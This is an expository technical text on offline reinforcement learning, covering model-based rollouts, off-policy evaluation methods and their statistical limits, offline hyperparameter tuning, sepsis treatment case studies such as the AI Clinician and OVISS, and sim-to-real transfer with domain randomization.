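Synthetic data can combine recorded behaviour in new ways. Yu and colleagues tested this by changing the goal after collecting the data. They took logs of a two-legged robot running, a four-legged robot running straight ahead and a robot arm opening a door, and recalculated the rewards for jumping, running at an angle and closing the door. The table gives returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the third.

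| New task | Average logged episode | Best logged episode | CQL (no model) | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump while running | −1,023 | 1,809 | 741 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
| Run at 30 degrees | 867 | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| Close the door | 5% | 100% | 36.7% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 98.3% |

All three model-based methods far exceeded the best logged jump. On the task of running at an angle, CQL also beat the best logged episode, so the model added less. Five percent of the logged episodes ended with the door closed, which makes the door result less surprising. The learner had to find the necessary movements in the log and use them reliably.

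Synthetic data can't supply facts about situations missing from the log. If no operator opened the valve beyond 60%, a million rollouts at 100% only repeat the model's untested prediction. The prediction may be right, particularly if engineers build known physics into the model, but the rollouts aren't evidence for it. A coverage audit should therefore exclude synthetic records from its counts.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this limit. In their worst case, any method loses at least about 0.5% of the maximum return if γ is 0.99 and the best policy spends 0.1% of its discounted time on unlogged state-action pairs. Poor data had a much larger effect in their experiments. With logs of equal size, MOReL's return on a four-legged robot was 3,663 when the log came from a partly trained policy and 1,001 when it came from random actions.

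### Large world models

A world model is a dynamics model that has learned to predict a rich environment, often directly from video. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, which they report no earlier agent had done. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent chooses based on the pixels on the screen. Dreamer 4 substantially outperformed the offline version of OpenAI's earlier VPT agent with a hundredth of the data. An agent could be the first to obtain diamonds this way and still fail in most attempts, so the result is better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably.

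The world model first learned to predict video, then the agent learned to imitate recorded actions and predict rewards, and finally reinforcement learning improved the policy inside the frozen world model. Several choices in this last stage limited the effect of model errors. Rollouts started from recorded situations, and a penalty kept the policy near the imitated one. The update also used only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a large overestimate got no extra weight.

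Dreamer 4's predecessor also found diamonds in Minecraft, but it learned by playing the game live. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained on Minecraft found them within 100 million steps.

The world model needed only a small amount of video with recorded actions and could learn the rest from video without them. This may matter more for robots and vehicles than the diamond result, because footage of a machine at work is often easier to get than a full record of its controls. Adding such footage is also a legitimate way to supply information missing from the original log, since it shows real events.

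Dreamer 4's result is only indirect evidence for robotics, because Minecraft follows fixed rules, while a real robot's parts wear and its sensors drift.

A learned model can also be useful after training. In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) describe a method that, before each action, predicts several steps ahead from the agent's current state and adjusts the policy to improve the predicted return. They report consistent gains over strong offline methods on simulated robots and mazes. The method adds a lot of computation at every step, though a faster version of the model kept much of the gain. On a real robot, this computation would have to finish before the next action is due.

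## Estimating a policy's value before it is used

Training usually ends with a prediction of the new policy's return, but that prediction comes from the same Q-function or model that the policy was trained to score well on. In the earlier two-state example, ordinary Q-learning predicted a return of 4.5, but the actual return was −9. Developers therefore need a separate estimate, preferably from records that training didn't use. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the return of one policy from data that another policy produced.

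### Importance sampling

Suppose a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients, each with five treatment decisions. At each decision, the new policy picks a single treatment, which matches the clinicians' choice 40% of the time. The return is 1 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the policy's value is the share of patients who would survive under it. Under the clinicians' decisions, 75% of patients survived.

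Importance sampling reweights the records to resemble what the new policy would have produced:

1. For each decision in a record, divide the probability that the new policy takes the logged action by the probability that the behaviour policy takes it.
2. Multiply these ratios to get the record's weight, w.
3. Multiply each record's return, G, by its weight, and average the results over all n records.

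V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

In the example, the ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 where the clinicians agreed with the policy and 0 where they didn't, so one disagreement gives the whole record a weight of 0. The chance of agreement at all five decisions is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. About 10 of the 1,000 records therefore have a nonzero weight, which is 2.5⁵, or nearly 98, for each.

If 8 of the 10 matching patients survived, the estimate is 8 × 97.7/1,000 = 78%. The estimate is unbiased as long as the probabilities are right and the clinicians sometimes chose each treatment that the policy would choose. But the number of matches varies by chance, and the estimate varies with it. Another log of the same size might have 14 matching records with 11 survivors, which would give an estimated survival rate of 107%. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is 28 percentage points.

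The hospital rarely knows the clinicians' probabilities and has to estimate them with a model, whose errors multiply over the five decisions. If the model estimates the chance of agreement at 45% instead of the true 40%, the weights are 54 instead of 98, and an estimate that should be 80% comes out at 44%.

### The weighted form and a realistic interval

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

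V = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Since every matching record in the example has the same weight, this is the survival rate among the matches. It is 8 of 10, or 80%, in the first log and 11 of 14, or 79%, in the second. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns, and an error that affects all the weights equally cancels out. The standard error falls to about 12.5 points, but the method has some bias in small samples. For example, if only one record has a nonzero weight, the estimate is that record's return, whatever its weight. This bias shrinks as the number of matches grows.

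The hospital in effect has a study of ten patients. With 8 survivors out of 10, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The clinicians' survival rate, measured on all 1,000 records, has an interval of 72% to 78%. So the hospital can't tell from the log whether the new policy would save more or fewer patients than the clinicians do. Narrowing the policy's interval to about five points either way would take about 246 matching records, which would require about 24,000 patients. With ten decisions per patient instead of five, only about one record in 9,500 would match the policy throughout.

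A policy that chooses between treatments at random gives partial weight to many records, so counting matches no longer works. Developers can instead calculate the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one record has a weight of 500 and the other nine have 50 each, it is only 3.3, because one patient supplies more than half the total weight. An estimate is hard to interpret without this number or a similar one.

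### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights. It works like fitted Q-iteration but evaluates a given policy instead of searching for the best one, so each training target uses the action that the policy would take in the next state:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

After enough passes, the average Q-value of the policy's first actions is the estimate.

The method makes much better use of the data because it doesn't need any patient's treatment to match the policy at all five decisions. Suppose that a patient in the example survives only if no complication follows any decision, that the policy's treatment causes one 4.4% of the time, and that the file records every complication. The survival rate is then 0.956⁵, or 80%. At each decision, about 320 to 400 patients had no earlier complication and received the policy's treatment, which is enough to estimate each risk quite precisely.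 The final estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, giving an interval of roughly 76% to 84%.

That precision depends on what the recorded state includes. If an early treatment weakens the kidneys and the harm appears only after the last decision, the method cannot link the two without kidney measurements. The estimate will then be wrong, and a larger log will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Extrapolation error also biases the estimate, because the target uses the policy's action even where no clinician took it. Using a fixed policy instead of the maximum keeps the method from selecting overestimated actions, but the candidate policy may already have learned to choose them during training. The exponential data requirement that Wang and colleagues proved for linear features applies to evaluating a given policy.

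### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate starts from the Q-values and uses importance weights to correct them. For each record, it calculates

V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ wₜ · (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))

and then averages over the records. V(s) is the Q-value of the policy's action in state s, and wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The bracket is the amount by which the Q-function was wrong at that step.

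Suppose each patient's treatment involves a single decision, and 400 of the clinicians' 1,000 choices match the policy's. Each match has a weight of 2.5, and 320 of those 400 patients survive. If the Q-function wrongly predicts 90% survival, the outcome minus the prediction is 0.1 for each survivor and −0.9 for each of the 80 deaths. The weighted total is 2.5 × (32 − 72) = −100, an average of −0.1 across all 1,000 patients. Adding this to the prediction gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

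The name means that the estimate is right in large samples if either the weights or the Q-values are right. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong even in large samples. Accurate Q-values also reduce the variance, because only the remaining errors receive large weights, but they can't remove it, since a complication after the fifth decision still has a weight of 98.

| Method | Main source of bias | Standard error in the five-decision example |
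|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Wrong probabilities for the clinicians' choices | 28 points |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same, plus a small-sample bias | About 12.5 points |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Incomplete state, poor fit or extrapolation | About 2 points |
| Doubly robust | Serious only if both the weights and the Q-values are wrong | About 7 points if the Q-values are right |

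It is sensible to run several of these methods and compare their estimates, because they fail for different reasons. But the estimates can agree and still be wrong if the methods share a fault. For example, all of them will be wrong if the data leaves out something that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, such as how ill a patient looked.

### High-confidence lower bounds

Someone deciding whether to use a policy usually cares less about its most likely value than about how bad it might be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, gave a method for computing a lower bound on a policy's expected return that holds with a chosen level of confidence. It calculates the weighted return wG for each record and applies a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its true mean.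 Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest:

lower bound = V − b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here b is the largest value that wG can take and δ is the accepted chance of error. In the hospital example, b is 97.7, so with δ at 0.05 the lower bound on the survival rate is 0.78 − 3.78 = −3.0, which is useless because a survival rate can't be negative. A standard inequality that also uses the observed variance gives −0.8. With Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital would need about 1.4 million patients to bring the bound within ten percentage points of the estimate.

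These bounds are loose because they allow for the worst possible distribution of values up to b. In the example, the ten weights are equal, so the bound can be calculated exactly, which gives a 95% lower bound of 49%, but real weights are rarely equal. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) gives a tighter bound, but its guarantee is only approximate. Bootstrapping means creating many new logs by sampling at random from the original, with repetition, estimating the value from each, and taking a low percentile of the estimates as the bound. The estimates can come from a learned model of the system, which lowers the variance but may add bias, or from a weighted doubly robust formula.

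A bootstrap can't produce outcomes that the log lacks. If all ten matching patients survived, every redrawn log gives a weighted estimate of 100%, so the bootstrap's lower bound is also 100%. The exact calculation gives a lower bound of 74%, because ten patients are too few to show how often rare deaths occur.

Testing many candidate policies makes any of these bounds less reliable. If 20 policies are all below the required standard and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming independent tests. Developers should therefore choose a candidate with one part of the log and calculate its bound with another. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues build the bound into the learning algorithm, so that the chance of returning a policy whose value is below a level the user sets is at most δ.

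### How published methods chose their settings

Every offline method has settings that affect the result, such as the strength of CQL's penalty or the expectile in IQL. In principle, researchers could choose these settings using off-policy evaluation. But for many published methods, they chose them by running policies in the real environment, or at least in the simulator that stood in for it. Jackson and colleagues describe this as using live evaluations to select a policy before deployment, and they point out that many papers did it implicitly while reporting only the best final score. The papers generally assumed that each policy's return could be measured precisely, which could take an unlimited number of live episodes. Some also changed the range of settings from task to task, in effect proposing a new method for each one.

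To measure how much a method relies on live trials for tuning, Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from those ranges. A simulated developer then receives eight of the policies and tries one per episode, using a rule that favours policies with high average returns and policies with few trials. After each episode, the researchers record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. Repeating this 500 times shows how the method performs with 1, 10 or 100 live trials, which is more informative than a single score after unlimited tuning.

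Trying more policies did not always help. On one of the Hopper logs, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had a mediocre average return but a higher maximum than policies that were consistently better. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while four others score 100 in 40% of episodes and 30 in the rest, for an average of 58. If a developer tries each policy once, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the four scores 100 and is chosen over the better policy. That chance is smaller if the developer tries only one or two of the four, which is why the results could get worse as a developer tried more policies.

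The three model-based methods in the comparison, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth of ten and never beat behaviour cloning on any task that didn't involve locomotion, whatever the number of trials. Their original papers had tested them mainly on simulated locomotion, so their settings probably suited those tasks. Earlier implementations also used the target environment's own rule for when an episode ends, which someone with only a log might not know. Jackson and colleagues kept this rule for comparability but advise against it.

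The published score of an offline method therefore often shows what it can do after tuning that a hospital or plant can't perform.

### SOReL: an estimate and a warning from the log alone

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to choose the settings and predict the return without any live trials. Their main method, SOReL (safe offline reinforcement learning), trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the log and treats them as samples from the range of systems consistent with the data. It then proceeds as follows:

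1. Choose the settings of the models and the ensemble by how well they predict the log.
2. Train a policy across all the models, with a memory of recent events so that it can adapt to whichever system it is in.
3. Run the policy in each model, and take the median return as the estimate and the spread as a measure of uncertainty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for different training settings, and keep the policy with the highest median.

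For step 1, they introduce the posterior information loss (PIL). With the usual type of model, it is the sum of the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction and the disagreement between the models, both relative to the noise. The settings should make the sum small and the two terms about equal. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the models are overconfident and the developer shouldn't trust the predicted return.

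Fellows and colleagues prove that the PIL also limits the regret, which is the return lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one:

regret ≤ 2R · √( 1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ)) )

R is the largest possible regret and I is the highest PIL under any policy. If γ is 0.99 and I is 0.001, the policy could lose up to 62% of R. Lowering that limit to 10% requires an I of about 0.000025, so the bound is more useful as a reason to minimise the PIL than as a guarantee for a particular system.

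The proof also uses the model's error in the states that policies would visit, whereas the practical method measures error on the logged data. Fellows and colleagues argue that the models will disagree where the log has little data, which should warn the developer. This is plausible but not certain, because models trained on the same log can share a mistake, as in the boiler valve example.

They tested SOReL in five simulated environments, with logs that they had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, and ran the policies live only to check the predictions. The main comparison was with fitted Q-evaluation. The average absolute error in the predicted return was:

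| Robot | SOReL | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 120 | 470 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 |

Fellows and colleagues describe SOReL's average error as less than a quarter of the other method's. This is true of the two robots together, but for HalfCheetah alone the ratio is slightly above a quarter. The HalfCheetah figures also exclude the log sizes at which the PIL was out of balance. This is reasonable if a developer would also discard those estimates, but it limits the comparison to cases that pass SOReL's own check.

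The warnings were useful in these tests. With small HalfCheetah logs, the two terms of the PIL were far apart and the predicted returns varied widely. With more data, the terms moved closer together and the median prediction approached the real return. On Hopper, the terms were balanced throughout but the range of predictions stayed wide, so a cautious developer would have waited to use the policy. When SOReL's predictions from little data were wrong, they were usually too low, which is the safer error.

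The experiments simplified the method. To save computing time, Fellows and colleagues kept the model settings fixed as the logs grew, and they tuned the policy's training settings for only one random seed and log size. They also erased the policy's memory for the comparison, because fitted Q-evaluation can't handle policies with memory. They accept that methods designed around the standard benchmarks, which have narrower coverage, can outperform SOReL on them. A hospital's log probably resembles those benchmarks more than it does the varied logs in the tests.

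### TOReL: choosing settings for other methods

TOReL (tuning for offline reinforcement learning) uses the same kind of ensemble to choose settings for existing methods. It trains a policy with each combination of settings, runs the policies in the learned models, and selects the combination whose policy has the highest predicted return. The predictions must rank good settings above bad ones, but the predicted returns themselves can be inaccurate.

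Fellows and colleagues tested this on 28 combinations of a method and a log. In 18 of them, the predicted and real returns had a statistically significant correlation above 0.5. Success depended heavily on the method, with ReBRAC meeting this standard on seven of eight logs and IQL on only two. For MOReL on one of the Walker2d logs, the correlation was −0.53, so settings with higher predicted returns tended to do worse.

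The usual off-policy evaluation methods did less well at the same job. On ten of the combinations, TOReL reached the standard six times and fitted Q-evaluation four times, while importance sampling and a doubly robust method each reached it once. For ReBRAC on two robot-hand tasks, importance sampling's estimates had a correlation of −0.66 with the real return, so choosing settings at random would have been better than following its ranking. The settings TOReL chose matched or beat those chosen by the other evaluation methods on every log in this comparison. Tuning ReBRAC live would have taken 5,000 to 36,000 further samples to match TOReL on four of the five tasks.

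These results come from single training runs, because the study already needed about 2,000. The random seed alone can change an offline method's outcome considerably, so small differences between the chosen settings mean little.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a natural candidate for these methods because doctors must repeatedly choose doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they disagree about which doses are best. Intensive care units also record a great deal of data.

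In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for dosing fluids and vasopressors that was learned from a public database of intensive care records. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups. The policy chose among 25 combinations of doses, and its reward depended on survival. Using off-policy evaluation, they estimated that the policy's treatment was on average reliably better than the clinicians'. In a separate set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients for whom the doses they received matched the policy's recommendations.

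Gottesman and colleagues objected to this kind of evaluation because, as in the hospital example, few patients receive the recommended treatment at every step, so the estimate can rest on a handful of records even if the database is large. They also warned about confounding, since doctors respond to signs of illness that the database omits. Confounding can also distort the mortality comparison. Patients who look well tend to receive low doses and survive, so even a policy that recommended low doses for everybody could appear to do well among the patients who matched it.

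Critics, including Jeter and colleagues, who examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients, also objected to its four-hour time steps. Blood pressure can fall and recover within minutes, so a four-hour average may combine the fall that led a doctor to give a drug with the recovery that the drug produced. The averaged data don't show the learner which came first.

Shorter steps fix this problem but make importance sampling harder. A five-day stay has 30 four-hour steps or 120 hourly ones. If clinicians agree with the policy 98% of the time at each step, 55% of the records match the policy at every step with four-hour steps, but only 9% do with hourly steps.

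Komorowski and colleagues replied with a fuller account of their methods, and they had already presented the AI Clinician as a system that needed prospective testing. This fairly answers the charge that they had overlooked the difficulty. But the records were still missing, and such an evaluation cannot support their claim that the policy was reliably better than clinicians.

### The vasopressin study

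Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined hospital mortality with blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure.

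The policy learned from 3,608 patients in five California hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on three outside datasets with 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals. In the outside data, the policy and the clinicians differed considerably:

| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from the onset of shock to starting | 5 | 4 |
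| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at that point | 9 | 7 |

Weighted importance sampling estimated an advantage of 31 points of reward for the policy, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. The researchers designed the reward scale, so these points don't translate directly into lives saved. On the 628 other patients from the California hospitals, the estimated difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129.

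A separate analysis compared hours in which clinicians' actions matched the policy's recommendations with hours in which they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This evaluation is more careful than the AI Clinician's, with hourly steps, one simple decision and several tests for confounding, but exact matches were again scarce. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the policy recommended it, but only 338 received it in the recommended hour. Those 338 are at most about 4% of the 8,884 outside patients whom the policy would have treated. The clinicians' behaviour provides the least direct evidence about the policy's main proposal, which is to give vasopressin to far more patients and at lower norepinephrine doses.

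The mortality result also depended on the researchers' choices. With γ at 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its interval included 1, the value that indicates no difference. The result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. In the largest outside dataset, adding variables for the hospital and the intensive care unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87 with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01.

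Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded cause would have to be linked to both agreement with the policy and death by a factor of about 1.46 to explain the whole association. That isn't very strong for severely ill patients, and the data didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. Two tests with deliberately irrelevant outcomes or treatments found no significant association, as expected, but their intervals reached 1.44 and 1.30, so the tests could have missed a moderate bias.

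Randomized trials offer a useful comparison, although they tested vasopressin-type drugs in general and not this policy. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) and advises caution because the benefit in OVISS was larger than expected. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* notes that one of the trials showed signs of better survival among patients who were on lower norepinephrine doses when they started vasopressin, so a benefit from starting earlier is plausible even without OVISS. But such a benefit wouldn't show that the learned policy is better than a doctor who starts the drug sooner. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

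No prospective trial of the OVISS policy appears to have reported results. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses it at the bedside, and HospiMedica reported that the researchers planned to introduce it in clinical settings. The closest test is the VASSPR trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to its published protocol, the hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and waiting until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the trial compares two fixed thresholds, it can show whether starting earlier helps, but it won't test the policy's hourly decisions for individual patients.

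## Training in a simulator and transferring the policy

In a simulator, a policy can try actions that don't appear in any log, and a crash does no damage. But the policy learns the simulator's behavior, which differs from the real machine's. Most work on this problem comes from robotics, where engineers can write down much of the physics and broken hardware is expensive.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

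*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the real system, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. A policy that scores 90 in simulation and 60 on the robot has a performance gap of 30.

A simulator doesn't have to be perfect for a policy to transfer well, as long as the policy tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore describe the goal as minimising the performance gap, which is the difference between how well the policy performs in each. The policy must also perform well, because one that never moves the robot may score equally badly in both and have a gap of zero.

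They trace the reality gap to many separate simplifications, including these:

| Source | Simplification in the simulator | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Objects touch at single points and never deform | Objects slip out of the robot's grasp |
| Dynamics | Wrong values for mass or friction | Movements overshoot or fall short |
| Dynamics | The battery always supplies full voltage | Too little torque for fast movements |
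| Sensing | Sensor noise has a fixed size and no pattern | The policy fails when errors depend on light, motion or surface |
| Sensing | Rooms have simple shapes and textures | The robot doesn't recognise objects or gets lost |
| Actuation | Motors respond instantly | Jerky, delayed or unstable movement, especially at speed |
| System design | Messages never arrive late or go missing | The robot freezes or slows down |
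| System design | No virtual walls or other safety mechanisms | The policy doesn't react properly when one intervenes |

Policies can exploit these errors during training, as they can with a model learned from logs.

### Measuring and correcting the simulator

Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe starts with a simulator that includes every variable relevant to the task. For a car that must stop before an obstacle, these include its speed, the friction between tyres and road, and the delay before the brakes act.

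The next step is system identification, which means choosing the simulator's parameters so that its behaviour matches recordings of the real system. With full braking, a car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose a test car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 8.4 m. If the brakes act at once, the friction coefficient is about 0.61. But a coefficient of 0.8 and a delay of 0.2 seconds would give the same result, because the car would cover 2 m before slowing and 6.4 m afterwards. A second test at 20 m/s can separate the two explanations, since the first predicts a distance of 33.6 m and the second 29.5 m. Engineers therefore need recordings that vary enough to tell the parameters apart.

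*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI calibrated a simulated five-fingered hand. They sent the same series of commands to the real and simulated hands and compared the joint positions. One error came from the structure of the model, which bent the two end joints of each finger by roughly the same amount, while on the real hand one joint bent before the other. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, then adjusted the parameters to minimise the remaining error. These changes improved performance significantly.

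Some effects are too complicated to model this way, such as the air flow around a fast drone. Engineers can instead train a network, called a learned residual model, to predict the difference between the simulator's output and the recorded outcome, and add that difference to the output at each step. If the simulator predicts a speed of 9.2 m/s after a short braking test and the recording shows 9.3, the training target is +0.1. Aljalbout and colleagues cite residual models for aerodynamic forces, contact between objects and a soft robot arm. Like any model learned from logs, residual models are unreliable in situations the recordings don't cover.

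### Observations and actions that transfer

Developers can also avoid part of the reality gap by choosing what the policy observes and controls. Depth measurements usually transfer better than colour images, which depend on lighting and materials that are hard to simulate. A fast conventional controller can carry out the policy's commands and correct small errors before the policy acts again. The control rate, filters and safety checks should be the same in the simulator as on the robot. Slower movement also reduces the effect of delays and of errors in the simulated forces.

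Simulated tests may not show which policy design will work better on a real robot. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a report on robot policies trained only in simulation, compares a policy that gave each joint of a robot arm an absolute target position with one that gave a change from the joint's current position. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the policy with absolute positions did much better on the real arm.

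### Domain randomization

After these steps, some parameters are still uncertain, and others change from day to day. Domain randomization trains one policy on many versions of the simulator so that it tolerates this variation. At the start of each episode, the program draws values such as friction, mass, delay and lighting from chosen ranges. The policy doesn't receive these values, and training maximizes its average return over the draws.

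Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s. It needs 6.4 m to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and 12.7 m if it is 0.4. A policy trained only at 0.8 learns to brake 6.4 m from the obstacle. On a road with a coefficient of 0.4, the car then hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

Now suppose that training samples the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9 and penalizes collisions heavily. If the policy can't observe friction, it will learn to brake 17 m from the obstacle, the stopping distance at 0.3. On good ground, where the coefficient is 0.8, the car stops more than 10 m short of the obstacle. On ice, where the coefficient is 0.1, the car needs 51 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

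The randomization range therefore matters for the same reason as a log's coverage, because training provides no evidence about conditions outside it. But widening the range can make the policy too cautious. If the range included ice, this policy would have to brake 51 m ahead on every road, even those without ice.

A policy isn't necessarily safe even within the range of conditions it was trained on, because training maximises an average. Suppose all friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.9 are equally likely, and the policy loses 1 point for each metre before the obstacle that it starts braking and 20 points for a collision. The policy with the highest average score starts braking at 13 m and hits the obstacle on the most slippery 15% of surfaces. Starting at 17 m, which avoids every collision, is best only if the collision penalty is at least 34 points.

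Randomizing simulated images can greatly improve how well a vision network works on real ones. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network on simulated images to estimate the position and orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without randomization, its orientation error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. When they randomized features such as lighting, materials and camera position, the error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

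### Setting the ranges automatically

Choosing ranges by hand becomes difficult when there are many parameters. Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Start the policy's training with a single simulator that uses the calibrated values.
2. Pick one parameter at random, set it to the upper or lower limit of its current range, and draw the others at random.
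3. Run the policy and record how well it does. After enough runs at that limit, widen the range if the average is above a chosen threshold, or narrow it if the average is below a second, lower threshold.
4. Continue training on simulators drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

By the end of training for the cube, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Real gravity doesn't vary this much, but Akkaya and colleagues hypothesised that so much variety prevents a network from memorising a solution for each simulator, so it has to learn to adapt.

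They tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes, from 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each policy:

| Randomization ranges | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
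| Automatic, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, with longer and larger-scale training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies were almost equally good in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did about five times better on the real hand. Training was also faster when the ranges started narrow than when they were wide from the start.

The automatic ranges depend on what the policy can handle, which may not match what the real system will encounter. For the car, the friction range would stop widening when the policy began to fail too often, whether or not the range included the coefficient for ice. Developers still need to compare the final ranges with real measurements.

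### Training against an adversary

Random draws may rarely produce the most harmful disturbances. Aljalbout and colleagues describe robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a method from Pinto and others that trains a second policy to find them. This adversary disturbs the robot, for example by pushing it, and earns more reward when the robot's return falls. As the adversary finds disturbances that exploit the robot's weaknesses, the robot's policy learns to withstand them.

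In the braking example, an adversary that can choose any coefficient from 0.3 to 0.9 will choose 0.3 whenever this causes a collision. The car therefore learns to brake for the worst case, at 17 m, even if the penalty for a collision is only 20. This is safer on slippery roads but slower on all the others.

Developers have to limit what the adversary can do. If it could remove nearly all friction, no braking policy would succeed and the car would learn nothing useful. But training within these limits gives no protection from disturbances outside them. Akkaya and colleagues used a simpler version, in which untrained networks with random weights produced the disturbances. These stood in for physical effects that the simulator omitted.

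### Why memory helps

A policy with memory can estimate how slippery the road is instead of treating every road as slippery. About 18 m from the obstacle, the car can brake fully for a tenth of a second. Its speed will fall by about 0.8 m/s if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but by only 0.4 m/s if it is 0.4. The car can compare its speed before and after braking to estimate the friction, then decide whether to keep braking or wait.

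Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyse this advantage mathematically in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They assume that one of a set of M simulators matches the real system exactly, and that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return over the set. They then bound how far this policy's real return falls below that of the best policy for the real system. They call this shortfall the "sim-to-real gap", but it differs from the performance gap, which compares the same policy's returns in simulation and in the real system.

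For the first step of the proof, suppose some policy with memory loses at most C in every simulator, so its average loss is also at most C. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is no larger, and its losses across the M simulators add up to at most MC. Each loss is measured against the best policy for that simulator, so none can be negative. The randomized policy's loss in the real system therefore can't exceed MC.

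It remains to find a policy with a small C. If the simulators differ clearly enough, a policy can try actions that distinguish them, rule out the ones that don't match, and then act optimally for the one that is left. The loss then grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in the task. If some simulators are too similar to distinguish, Chen and colleagues use a different policy and prove that, leaving out constants, the loss is at most

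D · √( M³ H log(MH) )

D is an upper bound on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. Because the loss grows roughly with the square root of H, a task 100 times as long has about ten times the total loss and a tenth of the loss per step. A policy without memory can't identify the system, and its worst-case loss grows in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues also prove that, even with memory, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to √H.

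These bounds are more useful for explaining why memory helps than for certifying a robot. With M and D both 10, the formula falls below the largest possible loss only for tasks longer than about 100,000 steps, even if we ignore the logarithm. At the cube-solving hand's rate of 12.5 actions per second, such a task would take over two hours.

The assumption about D also rules out permanent damage. A car that has crashed can't return to the road, so the theorem doesn't cover the braking example. If the system can't always recover, the loss may again be proportional to H, because a policy can make a fatal mistake before it has identified the system.

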